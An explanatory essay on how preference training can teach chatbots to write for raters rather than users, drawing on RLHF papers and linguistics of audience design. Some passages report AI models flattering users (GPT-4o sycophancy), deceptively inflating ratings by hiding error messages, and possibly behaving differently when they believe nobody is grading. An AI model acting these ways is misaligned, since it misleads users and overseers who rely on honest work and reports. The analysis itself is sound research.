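# Writing for the rater rather than the user in preference-trained dialogue models

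## Who reads a chatbot's reply during training and in use

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to converse partly from judgments of their replies. During training, the model writes several answers to the same message, a person or another program judges which is better, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the better one more likely. This is called preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the judging. The reader who matters in training is the rater, the person or program that scores or compares replies, whereas in everyday use it is the user. The rater is often not the user, and may know much less about why the question came up.

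In *Ghost evaluators in the weights*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, Florian Dietz describes a case where a chatbot may have written for a rater rather than its user. Dietz had brought up Scott Alexander's novel *Unsong* in a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude wrote "for anyone not familiar" before explaining the reference, although nobody else was in the conversation. Dietz guessed that the phrase was for an evaluator. If raters often lack the user's background, replies that explain obscure references will score better with them, and the model will keep explaining such references to users who already know them.

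This is thin anecdotal evidence. Dietz had noticed something similar twice, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched off, and the post includes no transcript or count. Dietz also told a commenter that Claude had written the post from his notes, so some of the wording of the hypothesis comes from the model it is about. The model could instead have learned the phrase from public text, where writers use it often, before any rater saw a reply.

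### From a rater's choice to a trained chatbot

The training process shows how a rater's taste could end up in a chatbot's phrasing. The standard public description is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which covers OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with a text-prediction model and tuned it on sample answers written by contractors. It then had the model write four to nine replies to a prompt and asked a contractor to rank them. Each ranking yields pairs with a winner and a loser, six pairs for four replies and thirty-six for nine.

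Because people are slow to rate replies, OpenAI next used their rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model to replace them. This network takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, so it can score any new reply without anyone reading it. In the last step, the chatbot answered prompts from a separate set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm shifted the chatbot toward answers that scored well.

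The reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, calls it the backbone of reward modelling. In symbols:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \quad \text{where } d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, together with any conversation before it. $y_w$ is the reply the rater chose (w for winner), $y_l$ is the one the rater passed over, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. $d$ is the score of $y_w$ minus the score of $y_l$, and $P$ is the probability that a rater who sees both replies picks $y_w$. The fraction turns $d$, which can be negative, into a probability between 0 and 1. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to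 about 88%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because only the difference matters. Training the reward model means adjusting $r$ until the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made, which InstructGPT did by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over all the pairs.

The chatbot's own training then maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

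where $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training gives reply $y$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it would have done so before this stage. The second term is a charge for drifting away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price (0.02 for InstructGPT). Without it, the chatbot tends to find odd replies that the reward model overrates. The version of InstructGPT that OpenAI preferred also had a term that preserved general language skills.

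No symbol in either formula stands for the user. What the user already knew, or wanted the answer for, counts only to the extent that the text in $x$ reveals it and the rater notices. A rater records the same choice whether they found an explanation useful themselves or thought the user would. InstructGPT's training also ended each exchange after a single reply, so the reward could not reflect anything the user might have said next. Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. These methods depend on raters just as much, so Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, extends almost all of his analysis of raters' roles to them.

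### Four rater positions

InstructGPT used third-party raters, people who read a conversation without having taken part in it. In linguists' terms for conversation, the user was the addressee and the rater was an overhearer. About 40 contractors judged replies to prompts that came mostly from customers trying OpenAI's models on a web page called the Playground. The contractors saw the prompt and the candidate replies, but not who had written the prompt or where the answer would go. OpenAI asked them to infer what the user intended and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, it told them to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

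Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labelers had not written the prompts, so a user's intention could differ from what a labeler inferred. The labelers also did not bear the consequences of a bad answer. Their own stake was in doing the job as OpenAI had defined it, and OpenAI had chosen them partly for how well their rankings matched those of its researchers.

Any two labelers typically agreed on about 73% of comparisons. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, which is decent evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 individuals. But the second group were also third-party raters, so their agreement with the first group does not show whether the people who wrote the prompts would have chosen the same replies.

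For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid workers to chat with a model about tasks they chose themselves, so the rater was also the user. At each turn the worker saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. (In a separate exercise, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse one.) The detailed instructions told workers to ask whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me" or to draw out information that would make later help easier. Workers didn't have to guess what a prompt meant, because they had written it themselves. A clarifying question can do well under this test because the worker is about to answer it and see what follows.

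The workers who rated replies during training often made up the needs behind their prompts. Anthropic sent its regular workers lists of things to try, such as pasting in a text from the internet and asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who supplied about 80% of the data, were paid by the task, and Bai and colleagues observed that this encouraged quicker conversations. The workers also often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, a fault that someone who needed the page would probably have found by clicking the link.

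When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of these comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This figure is not a reliable measure of the difference between taking part in a conversation and reading it afterwards, because Anthropic had not selected its workers for agreement and the team suspected that the sample was poor. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, those who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, so subject matter also affected agreement.

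What a paid rater wants also depends on the role the developer has assigned. Coyne distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or community standards, or hold some authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. None of these roles requires the rater to be the person who needs the answer. OpenAI screened contractors against its researchers' rankings, which fits the first role well, but it also asked them to infer the user's intent, which looks more like the second. Anthropic's approach is harder to classify because it largely let workers apply their own idea of what was helpful.

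A real user who clicks thumbs-up, or picks between two replies that ChatGPT shows side by side, does need the answer. This rater took part in the conversation, knows relevant things that were never typed into it, and is affected by the result. But users usually click while reading, before they can find out whether the advice works. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight. Even when the user is the rater, what they want when they click may differ from what they would want a week later.

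The fourth position belongs to an automated grader. For mathematics and code this can be a simple rule or a set of test cases. For open-ended replies developers increasingly use a language model with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as

$$r_{\mathcal{R}}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

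where $\mathcal{R}$ is the rubric, $c_k$ is one of its $K$ criteria, $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the score that reply $y$ earns on that criterion, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. The criteria may be general principles that apply to every prompt, or a checklist written for one prompt.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models from the training of its V4 series, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to verify, it prepared rubric-guided training data and trained a single language model to write replies and evaluate them at the same time. This required only a small set of human annotations. Shan and Shao also cover systems that revise the rubric as the chatbot changes, and warn that these risk feedback loops and drifting criteria.

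An automated grader sees whatever text the developer gives it and is unaffected if the advice is bad. It judges replies by its criteria rather than by wants of its own. This can help the user. A developer could write a criterion against explaining what the user evidently knows, and a grader given the whole conversation could apply it more carefully than a hurried contractor would. But a criterion that rewards explaining specialised references would have given Claude credit for its aside about *Unsong*, whoever was asking.

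Current chatbots can learn from several of these kinds of readers at once. OpenAI says it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the reply, among other things, when it chooses and weights reward signals. An odd phrase in a 2026 model's reply can therefore rarely be traced to one kind of rater, and outsiders can seldom check its source because companies publish little of the data.

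### Two questions to keep apart

If raters and users preferred the same replies, a model that wrote for the rater would serve the user just as well, and Dietz's guess would have little practical importance. The four positions give reasons to expect a mismatch, based on what the rater knows and has at stake, but they don't measure it. Lambert lists as an open question whether labels that people make at work carry over to end users. The size of any mismatch also matters. An unneeded "for anyone not familiar" takes a second to read, but a long, confident answer to a poorly posed question could do the user much more harm.

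If a model favours the rater, it may do so out of a learned habit, following a pattern that training rewarded without estimating who is judging. InstructGPT is a likely example. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and discussed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from their instructions to labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and that the reward model had learned the labelers' preference for hedging. This explanation doesn't require InstructGPT to represent a labeler.

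The model may instead have an imagined rater, an internal representation of an evaluator that influences what it writes. A single reply can look the same whether it comes from a habit or an imagined rater, so researchers can tell the two apart by changing who appears to be judging and keeping everything else fixed. If the model is told that the evaluator is an expert on *Unsong*, it should still explain the novel if it explains obscure novels out of habit, but shorten or drop the explanation if it is writing for an imagined rater. Changing the topic would be a poor test because an obscure title may itself trigger the habit. Researchers can also look inside the model for grader awareness, signs that it is taking account of being graded.

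How a developer should correct the behaviour depends on whether it is a habit or a response to an imagined rater. Better-informed raters or a better rubric might train away a habit. If the model is imagining a rater, the same correction might only teach it to expect a different one, and its behaviour could shift again whenever it concluded that nobody was grading. Dietz's post leans toward habit, calling the phrase "optimization residue", but one conversation about one novel isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

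## How people speak when someone else is listening

People often speak to one person while others listen, as when a lawyer questions a witness in front of a jury. Since the late 1970s, sociologists, linguists and psychologists have studied how these other listeners affect what a speaker says. In *Audience design in meaning and reference*, Clark and Murphy (1982) argued that speakers design each utterance for specific listeners, which they called audience design, and that those listeners rely on this to work out what the utterance means. For example, if a friend says that Jessica is going to help, the listener will assume the friend means a Jessica they both know. Other researchers have since applied the term to adjustments for anyone who will hear, including people the speaker isn't addressing.

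### The roles a listener can have

In the essay "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman objected that the words "speaker" and "hearer" were too crude for most real talk. He separated ratified participants, who have a recognised place in the conversation, from bystanders, who don't. The audience at a live interview is ratified even though it stays silent, but a child listening to its parents through a door is a bystander. A speaker may address only some of the ratified participants. Among bystanders, Goffman distinguished overhearers, who catch the talk by accident, from eavesdroppers, who set out to catch it.

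In *Hearers and speech acts*, Clark and Carlson (1982) explained what an utterance does for "side participants", the ratified participants whom the speaker isn't addressing. In their account, every utterance performs two acts. Suppose Ann is having dinner with Ben and Carla and asks Ben to drive them home. The first act is the request, which only Ben can grant. The second is an "informative", which lets both Ben and Carla know that she has made the request. Ann can then suggest another glass of wine to Carla and expect her to see why. A stranger at the next table may overhear and reach the same conclusion, but Ann has no duty to make sure the stranger understands.

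The linguist Allan Bell ranked the roles by three properties in *Language style as audience design* (1984). The version below follows that paper, in which "auditor" means much the same as Clark and Carlson's "side participant".

| Role | Speaker knows they are there | Speaker accepts them as taking part | Speaker addresses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | yes | yes | yes |
| Auditor | yes | yes | no |
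| Overhearer | yes | no | no |
| Eavesdropper | no | no | no |

These writers use the last two terms slightly differently. Goffman calls someone an eavesdropper if they intend to listen, whereas Bell uses the word for someone the speaker doesn't know is there. Clark later used "overhearer" for everyone outside the conversation. As *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) explains, he then divided overhearers into bystanders, who the speaker knows are present, and eavesdroppers, who listen secretly or at a later time. Under this division, a third-party rater who reads a conversation the following week is an eavesdropper.

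Bell points out that eavesdroppers cannot affect a speaker's style, because the speaker doesn't know they are there. That is true of a person speaking on one occasion, but a rater can influence a chatbot through training even if the model doesn't represent a rater.

### How much each kind of listener matters

Bell's main claim is that people adjust their speech most for the addressee, less for an auditor and least for an overhearer. He adds that if a feature of speech varies with a distant role, it also varies with all the nearer ones. To test this, linguists count how often someone uses a standard form, such as "walking", rather than a local one, such as "walkin'". A speaker who uses the standard form 40% of the time with a friend and 60% of the time with a stranger has shifted by 20 percentage points.

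Bell reanalysed other people's recordings, including those the linguist Derek Bickerton had made in Hawaii of a man he called Sailor, who moved between Hawaiian creole and standard English. Three features of Sailor's speech shifted towards standard English by an average of 62 points when he talked to Bickerton instead of a close friend, and by 29 when Bickerton merely joined a group of Sailor's peers. In a Swedish study, speakers shifted by an average of 28 points when they addressed an interviewer and by 12 when a stranger sat in on a conversation among peers.

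The third set of recordings, from a village in Northern Ireland, gave less consistent results. Two villagers talked to an English outsider, and also to each other while he was present. On the "-ing" ending, one villager shifted by 61 points when addressing the outsider and by 37 when he only listened, but the other shifted by nearly the same amount in both cases, 22 and 18 points. On two other features of pronunciation, both villagers shifted by 15 to 32 points when they addressed the outsider and by at most 6 when he only listened.

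This is reasonable evidence that auditors matter less than addressees, though it comes from only a few speakers. Bell had no measurements for overhearers. He suggested that the effect might halve with each step outwards, but called this "pure supposition". He also reported two stories about bilinguals. At an inn in Oberwart, Austria, a group speaking Hungarian switched to German when people at a nearby table asked them to. In a bar in East Sutherland, Scotland, a group speaking Gaelic refused a similar request to switch to English.

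Bell thought that broadcasting reverses his ranking, which would otherwise make raters a minor influence on anyone who spoke like a human being. In an interview, the audience at home may matter more to the speakers than they matter to each other. His example is Jimmy Carter's interview with Robert Scheer of *Playboy* during the 1976 US presidential campaign. As he was leaving, Carter dropped his careful interview manner and made remarks about lust, using expressions such as "shack up with". Bell judged that these remarks suited Scheer and the magazine's usual readers. They offended many of Carter's supporters, some of whom would never have opened *Playboy* but whose reaction counted in an election year. Like those supporters, a rater is remote from the conversation but has a large influence on its consequences.

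### Speaking with absent people in mind

People who never hear a speaker can still influence how the speaker talks. Bell calls these people referees and says they have an "umpiring role" in the speaker's mind. In referee design, the speaker shifts from the style that would suit the addressee towards the style of an absent group.

The group that influences how someone speaks may be their own. Jenny Cheshire recorded teenage boys in Reading, England, most of whom used more standard grammar with a teacher than with their friends. One boy who hated school didn't make this shift on a key feature. Another, who had just come back after months of truancy, used far more nonstandard forms with the teacher than he did otherwise. Bell thinks both boys were speaking as members of their peer group, even though they were talking to a teacher.

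The absent group may also be one the speaker admires but doesn't belong to, as when British pop singers put on American accents. The singers make mistakes and overdo some sounds because no American is there to correct them. Their British fans don't notice, so a few conspicuous features are enough. A chatbot that writes for an imagined rater is in a similar position in everyday use, since the rater never replies and the user doesn't know what the rater would have liked.

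Bell also applies the idea to shop staff. The linguist William Labov asked sales assistants in three New York department stores a question and noted whether they pronounced the "r" after a vowel. Although the customer was always Labov, the assistants' speech differed about twice as much between stores as between assistants of different ages or races, and it matched the social standing of each store's customers. Bell concludes that the assistants were addressing the store's ideal customer. He expects that in a longer exchange they would begin to adjust to the real customer.

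A sales assistant could do this by imagining a typical customer, or could have learned the way people talk in that store. Labov's data don't show which. Bell's own recordings of New Zealand radio come a little closer to separating the two explanations. Four newscasters each read the news on two stations that shared studios, so the speaker, topic and setting stayed the same while the audience changed. All four used more standard pronunciation of the "t" between vowels on the station with the higher-status audience. A single fixed habit can't explain that change, but each newscaster could have had a separate habit for each station, because they always knew which station they were on.

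A topic can also lead people to speak as they would to a listener who isn't there. Nikolas Coupland recorded a travel agency assistant talking to clients and colleagues. Her pronunciation of "t" shifted by 31 points when she moved between work and other subjects with the same colleagues, and by 55 points across clients of different social classes. Bell's explanation is that people associate a topic with those they usually discuss it with, and speak somewhat as if those people were there. He adds that speakers needn't be conscious of any such person. If he is right, a mention of an obscure novel could bring out the manner of someone explaining it to strangers, even with no stranger in mind.

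All these studies concern pronunciation, grammar or the choice between languages. They don't address whether an absent audience also changes how much a speaker explains, which is probably the more important question for chatbots.

### Four attitudes to an overhearer

How speakers treat an overhearer depends on what they want that person to understand. *Concealing One's Meaning from Overhearers* (Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer, 1987) describes four attitudes that a speaker can take.

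Indifference means the speaker doesn't care whether the overhearer can follow. For example, two friends on a train might talk about "what happened at Sam's" and leave the other passengers to guess what they mean.

With disclosure, the speaker makes sure the overhearer can follow. While a waiter stands nearby, a diner tells her companion that she ordered the soup forty minutes ago. The companion was there when she ordered it, so the details are for the waiter.

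Concealment means keeping an overhearer from understanding what is said, without hiding that there is something to understand. Parents do this when they spell out "ice cream" in front of a small child, who may well notice that they are keeping something secret.

Disguise goes further and misleads the overhearer about what the speaker means. A couple at a party have agreed that "did you feed the cat?" means "let's go home". Their host hears a question about a cat and has no reason to suspect anything else.

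Concealment and disguise work only if the addressee knows something that the overhearer doesn't, such as how to spell or what the couple agreed beforehand. For disclosure, the speaker has to supply the information the overhearer lacks, so the addressee has to listen to things they already know. Doing this at every turn would make the conversation much slower for the addressee. Claude's aside about *Unsong* looks like disclosure.

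### Why overhearers understand less

Overhearers may understand less than addressees because they lack background. In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested whether a difference remains when everyone has the same background. One person told another how to put twelve complex figures in order, while a third listened and tried to order the same figures. All three began as strangers with the same information. The overhearers heard every word but placed the figures less accurately than the addressees did.

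Schober and Clark's explanation is that only the addressee, not the overhearer, can steer the conversation. The figures had no standard names, so a speaker had to try out a description, perhaps saying that one looked like a dancer. An addressee who wasn't sure could ask whether the speaker meant the one with a leg sticking out, and the speaker would add detail until the addressee understood. In a similar example from Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), a listener asks, "you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?" Such questions are grounding acts, which establish shared understanding. Acknowledgements such as "okay" and "got it" are also grounding acts, and they signal that the speaker can move on.

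The conversation therefore runs at the addressee's pace. An overhearer who is baffled by "dancer" can't ask what it means, and by the time it might have become clear, the other two have moved on to the next figure. Galati and Brennan (2010) describe how a speaker often introduces an unfamiliar object with a long, tentative description, then shortens it and drops hedges such as "sort of" once the addressee has accepted or changed it. Later mentions may therefore be even harder to follow for an overhearer who never understood the long description.

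Overhearers also seem to remember less of a conversation than the people taking part in it. *Remembering conversation in group settings* tested 60 participants on 60 conversations and found that overhearers recalled significantly less after a brief delay. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) reports that AI models that take in both images and text also have difficulty as overhearers.

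For chatbots, this means that giving a third-party rater the complete transcript doesn't put the rater in the user's place. InstructGPT's contractors couldn't ask a prompt's author what a phrase meant. A clarifying question that removes a user's confusion might look like a delay to a rater who was never confused, or who was confused about something else. However, Schober and Clark measured only how well people understood, not which way of talking an overhearer would have preferred.

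### News interviews

The broadcast news interview is the closest human case of talk meant for someone other than the addressee. The interviewer and guest talk to each other, but for an audience that can't join in. *Conversation Analysis in the News Interview* groups it with courtroom examinations and debates, which also have stricter rules about turns than ordinary conversation.

Heritage (1985), in *Analyzing news interviews*, observed that news interviewers mostly go straight from an answer to the next question, without the "oh", "mm-hm" or "really?" that usually follows an answer in ordinary conversation. Withholding these responses leaves the answer open to the audience. An "oh" would present the interviewer as the person who has just learned something, and the audience would become onlookers at a private exchange.

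Interviewers also say things for the audience's benefit. Heritage describes how they restate a guest's answer, often sharpening it or drawing out an implication, and invite the guest to agree. The guest already knows what he or she said, so the restatement serves partly to make the answer clear to people at home. Interviewers may repeat a question for the audience too. Greiffenhagen (2009) recalls in *News interviews* that the BBC's Jeremy Paxman once asked the former Home Secretary Michael Howard the same question twelve times. Paxman can hardly have expected a better answer by the twelfth time, but the repetition showed viewers that Howard had failed to give one.

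Withholding "oh" and "mm-hm" also helps an interviewer stay neutral. An "oh" can suggest that the interviewer accepts the answer as true, and a "yes" can sound like agreement. Clayman (2002) cites Heritage's study for this point, as one of several on how interviewers in Britain and the United States try to look impartial. They also avoid assertions of their own, according to *Conversation Analysis and News Interviews*, except to lead into a question or report what someone else thinks. The silence after an answer therefore can't be treated as wholly for listeners' benefit. Heritage used recordings of real broadcasts, where interviewers always have both an audience and a duty of neutrality, so he could not separate the effects of the two.

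The news interview shows that people speaking for an audience can leave out things that would help the person they are addressing, as well as add things. When the interviewer doesn't say "mm-hm", the guest gets no sign of having made sense. Guests accept this because they know about the audience and want to reach it themselves. A chatbot's user has come for an answer and hasn't agreed to give anything up for an audience.

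### Whether speakers keep track of their listeners at all

The evidence so far suggests that speakers take into account everyone within earshot, and even some people who can't hear them. A group of experiments, however, suggests that speakers often fail to allow for the one person they are talking to.

The best-known of these is Horton and Keysar's *When do speakers take into account common ground?* (1996). Common ground is the information that speaker and addressee take themselves to share. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Common Ground* explain the design with triangles. A speaker has to describe a large triangle and can also see a small one. When the addressee can see the small triangle too, "the big triangle" is a helpful description. When only the speaker can see it, "the triangle" would do, because the addressee has nothing to compare the large triangle with and "big" doesn't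 help.

Speakers with no time limit took into account what the addressee could see, and said "big" when both people could see both triangles. Under time pressure, they stopped making this adjustment. Horton and Keysar inferred that people plan an utterance from their own point of view and only then check it against what the addressee knows. The check takes effort, so speakers skip it when they are in a hurry.

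In a later experiment by Liane Wardlow Lane and Michael Liersch (2012), speakers could earn points or cash for keeping the hidden object secret. The reward made them more likely to give it away by saying "big", so their trouble can't have been a lack of motivation. Thinking about the secret may have made it harder to leave out.

*Unconfounding Common Ground* (Keysar, 1997) calls for stricter rules of evidence across the whole field. Whatever a speaker shares with an addressee, the speaker also knows. A man who says "Jessica" to a friend who knows her may have considered what the friend knows, or may have used the name that came to him first. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs cases in which the speaker's knowledge differs from the shared knowledge, as with the hidden triangle. By this standard, much apparent audience design is weak evidence that speakers consider what their addressees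 know. A chatbot's well-judged reply is similarly weak evidence that the model adapted to the user, because the same reply might have suited anyone who asked.

One reply to Horton and Keysar is that the beginning of an utterance is the wrong place to look for signs that speakers adapt to their addressees. Clark and Krych (2004) filmed pairs in which a director told a builder how to make ten Lego models. Some directors could see what the builder was doing, some couldn't, and others recorded their instructions on tape. Pairs were much slower when the director couldn't see the builder's workspace, and builders working from a tape made many more mistakes. Directors who could see the workspace often changed a sentence halfway through when the builder nodded or held a block over the wrong place. In ordinary conversation, then, a speaker can start with a rough attempt and correct it as the addressee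 reacts.

This reply explains how speakers manage despite self-centred first attempts, but only when an addressee reacts. The makers of the tapes had no such addressee, and their listeners did worse as a result. A chatbot is in between, because it gets no reaction while it writes a response, but the user can object afterwards.

The other reply is that speakers do rarely work out what their listeners know, but don't need to. Earlier theorists, including Clark, had proposed that people keep something like a "reference diary", a mental log of events that records who was present for each. Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, doubted that anyone could keep one. Suppose five people are talking and Beth announces that she is quitting her job. Each of the others would have to note that all the rest had heard and understood her, and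 then do the same for every other remark. It would also be hard to decide what counts as a single entry, since a birthday party could be one event or many.

Horton and Gerrig propose that ordinary memory explains most of how speakers adjust what they say to their listeners. Seeing or hearing someone makes the things connected with that person come to mind easily, and the speaker talks about them. If Alan looked shocked at Beth's news, seeing him later may remind the speaker of the news, and the speaker will mention it to him without explanation. The account also predicts mistakes. If Claire was there too but did nothing memorable, the speaker may forget that she knows the news and tell her again.

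Horton and Gerrig looked for signs of these processes in 40 transcripts of telephone calls between friends or relatives, ten minutes from each. Callers frequently brought up people and events without any visible effort to establish that the other person knew of them. But one caller, about to describe a friend who was a Marine pilot, stopped and said, "I'm trying to think if you had ever met this guy." Speakers can deliberately consider what a listener knows, and sometimes do, but Horton and Gerrig claim that they seldom have to.

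Experiments give the memory account some support. The University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground* notes describe work in which Horton had people learn different categories of words with different partners, such as musical instruments with one and birds with another. People later retrieved words more easily when the partner associated with them was present. In a study by Horton and Daniel Spieler (2007), young adults gave shorter descriptions to a partner with whom they had already discussed the objects than to a new one. Older adults showed no such difference, as expected if the adjustment depends on a kind of memory that weakens with age. This result is consistent with the memory account but doesn't prove it, because age affects much else besides memory.

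If the memory account is right, a learned habit is harder to distinguish from writing for an imagined rater than it seems. Someone told that a listener is an engineer might leave out explanations because of past conversations with engineers, without considering what this one knows. A chatbot told that its evaluator is an expert on *Unsong* might likewise shorten its reply because people in its training text explain less around experts. The shorter reply wouldn't show that the chatbot had worked out what the evaluator wanted.

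## Why training on ratings could favour the rater over the user

Training makes whatever raters reward more common, so a chatbot could come to write for its raters without representing them at all. A news interviewer who restates an answer for viewers at home, by contrast, knows that the viewers are there. The only assumption is that a reply's value to the rater can differ from its value to the user.

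### What training raises

Let $v_U(x,y)$ be the value of reply $y$ to the user who sent prompt $x$, and $v_R(x,y)$ its value to a rater. Suppose the reward model has learned $v_R$ perfectly. Preference training then looks for the chatbot with the highest average $v_R$, after subtracting the charge for drifting from the starting model. The best possible chatbot gives reply $y$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x) \, e^{v_R(x,y)/\beta}$$

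where $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ and $\beta$ are the starting model and the price of drifting, as before, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old one times the exponential of reward over $\beta$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula in much the same notation.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any candidate chatbot $\pi$, the quantity that training maximises can be rewritten as

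$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every candidate. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so no candidate can do better than $\pi^*$. Real training adjusts a network step by step and may stop well short of this optimum, but the formula gives the direction in which training pushes the network.

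When two replies to the same prompt are compared, $Z(x)$ cancels, so training multiplies the odds of reply $a$ over reply $b$ by $e^{(v_R(x,a)-v_R(x,b))/\beta}$, which does not include $v_U$. The user still benefits when $v_U$ and $v_R$ rise and fall together, because a small amount of training changes average $v_U$ in proportion to their covariance across the replies that the model already gives. This covariance is probably positive overall, since raters and users both like correct, readable answers. The problem is limited to features of a reply that help one and not the other.

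### A worked example

Take a reply that could include an explanation of an obscure reference or leave it out. All the numbers here are invented. The explanation is worth 1 to a reader who needs it and costs 0.3 to a reader who doesn't. If 70% of raters need it but only 5% of users do, its average value to each group is

$$\text{raters: } 0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.61$$

$$\text{users: } 0.05 \times 1 - 0.95 \times 0.3 = -0.235$$

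Suppose the starting model explains half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training on the raters' values multiplies the odds of explaining by $e^{6.1}$, about 446, so the model then explains 99.8% of the time. Training on the users' values multiplies the odds by $e^{-2.35}$, about 0.095, so the model explains about 9% of the time.

The size of this effect depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1, the two figures would be 65% and 44%. The starting point matters less than one might expect, since training on raters at the original $\beta$ would bring the model to 82% even if it had explained only 1% of the time beforehand.

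The raters' needs affect training through the scores, so a model with no concept of a rater or of being graded would change in the same way.

The example simplifies how developers learn what raters value. They usually collect choices between replies, and a choice doesn't record how much the rater cared. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. If every rater picks the version that suits them, 70% choose the explanation, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.85 points instead of 0.61, so the model again explains nearly always.

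The two methods give different results when 40% of raters need the explanation. The explanation's average value would be 0.22, enough for a model trained on average value to explain 90% of the time. But most raters would vote against the explanation, and a model trained on their votes would explain only about 2% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students to say less about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. They also show that comparisons rank replies by average value when the variation between raters is independent for each reply and follows the same pattern. That condition fails here because a reader's need for the explanation affects only the value of the reply that includes it.

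### Raters who want the same thing but see less

The raters in the example have different needs from the users. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) showed that a difference in knowledge is enough to cause the problem, even if the rater wants exactly the right outcome.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs two software packages and the rater sees only a log. By default, the log shows nothing when the second installation succeeds. A "verbose" setting produces a long record, which the rater would rather not read. If the rater suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the verbose setting gets better ratings and the assistant learns to use it. The researchers call this overjustification, meaning that the model produces a worse result that the rater is less likely to underrate. They compare it to a PhD student who could report the week's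 work in 15 minutes but spends a whole hour-long meeting with an adviser on it, leaving no time to plan what comes next.

The opposite fault is deceptive inflation, where the model scores better by leading the rater to overrate its work, for instance by hiding error messages. Lang and colleagues proved that if the ratings and the true goal favour different behaviour, a model that is best by the ratings alone must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and the experiments used simulated raters on toy tasks. The proof doesn't show how often either fault occurs in chatbots. But "for anyone not familiar" would fit overjustification well, because it makes the reply slightly worse for the user while showing an outsider why the reply mentions an odd novel.

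### Signs to look for, and their innocent explanations

If training favours raters in this way, the model's replies should show habits that suit raters better than users. Researchers can check whether a habit came from public text instead by comparing versions of the same model from before and after preference training. Each habit also has a more specific possible explanation that doesn't involve favouring the rater.

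The clearest sign of writing for the rater is explaining what the user already knows, as in the aside about *Unsong* that prompted *Ghost evaluators in the weights*. But a model may also do this because the user's knowledge is unclear, or because some facts are too important to leave out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "factual floor" for health advice, a set of core facts that every user should get when relevant, whatever their apparent expertise. A fair test therefore needs a topic where leaving facts out would harm nobody, and a user whose messages prove that they already know those facts.

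The same study contains some evidence that models do not explain everything for the sake of an uninformed rater. In April and May 2026, Yousefi and colleagues asked six models about giving up smoking, in the voices of twelve invented users. Five of the models gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, covered an average of 4.17 out of seven facts for novices and 2.74 for experts. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with slightly more for experts (4.92) than for novices (4.72). The invented users also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the whole reason for these differences.

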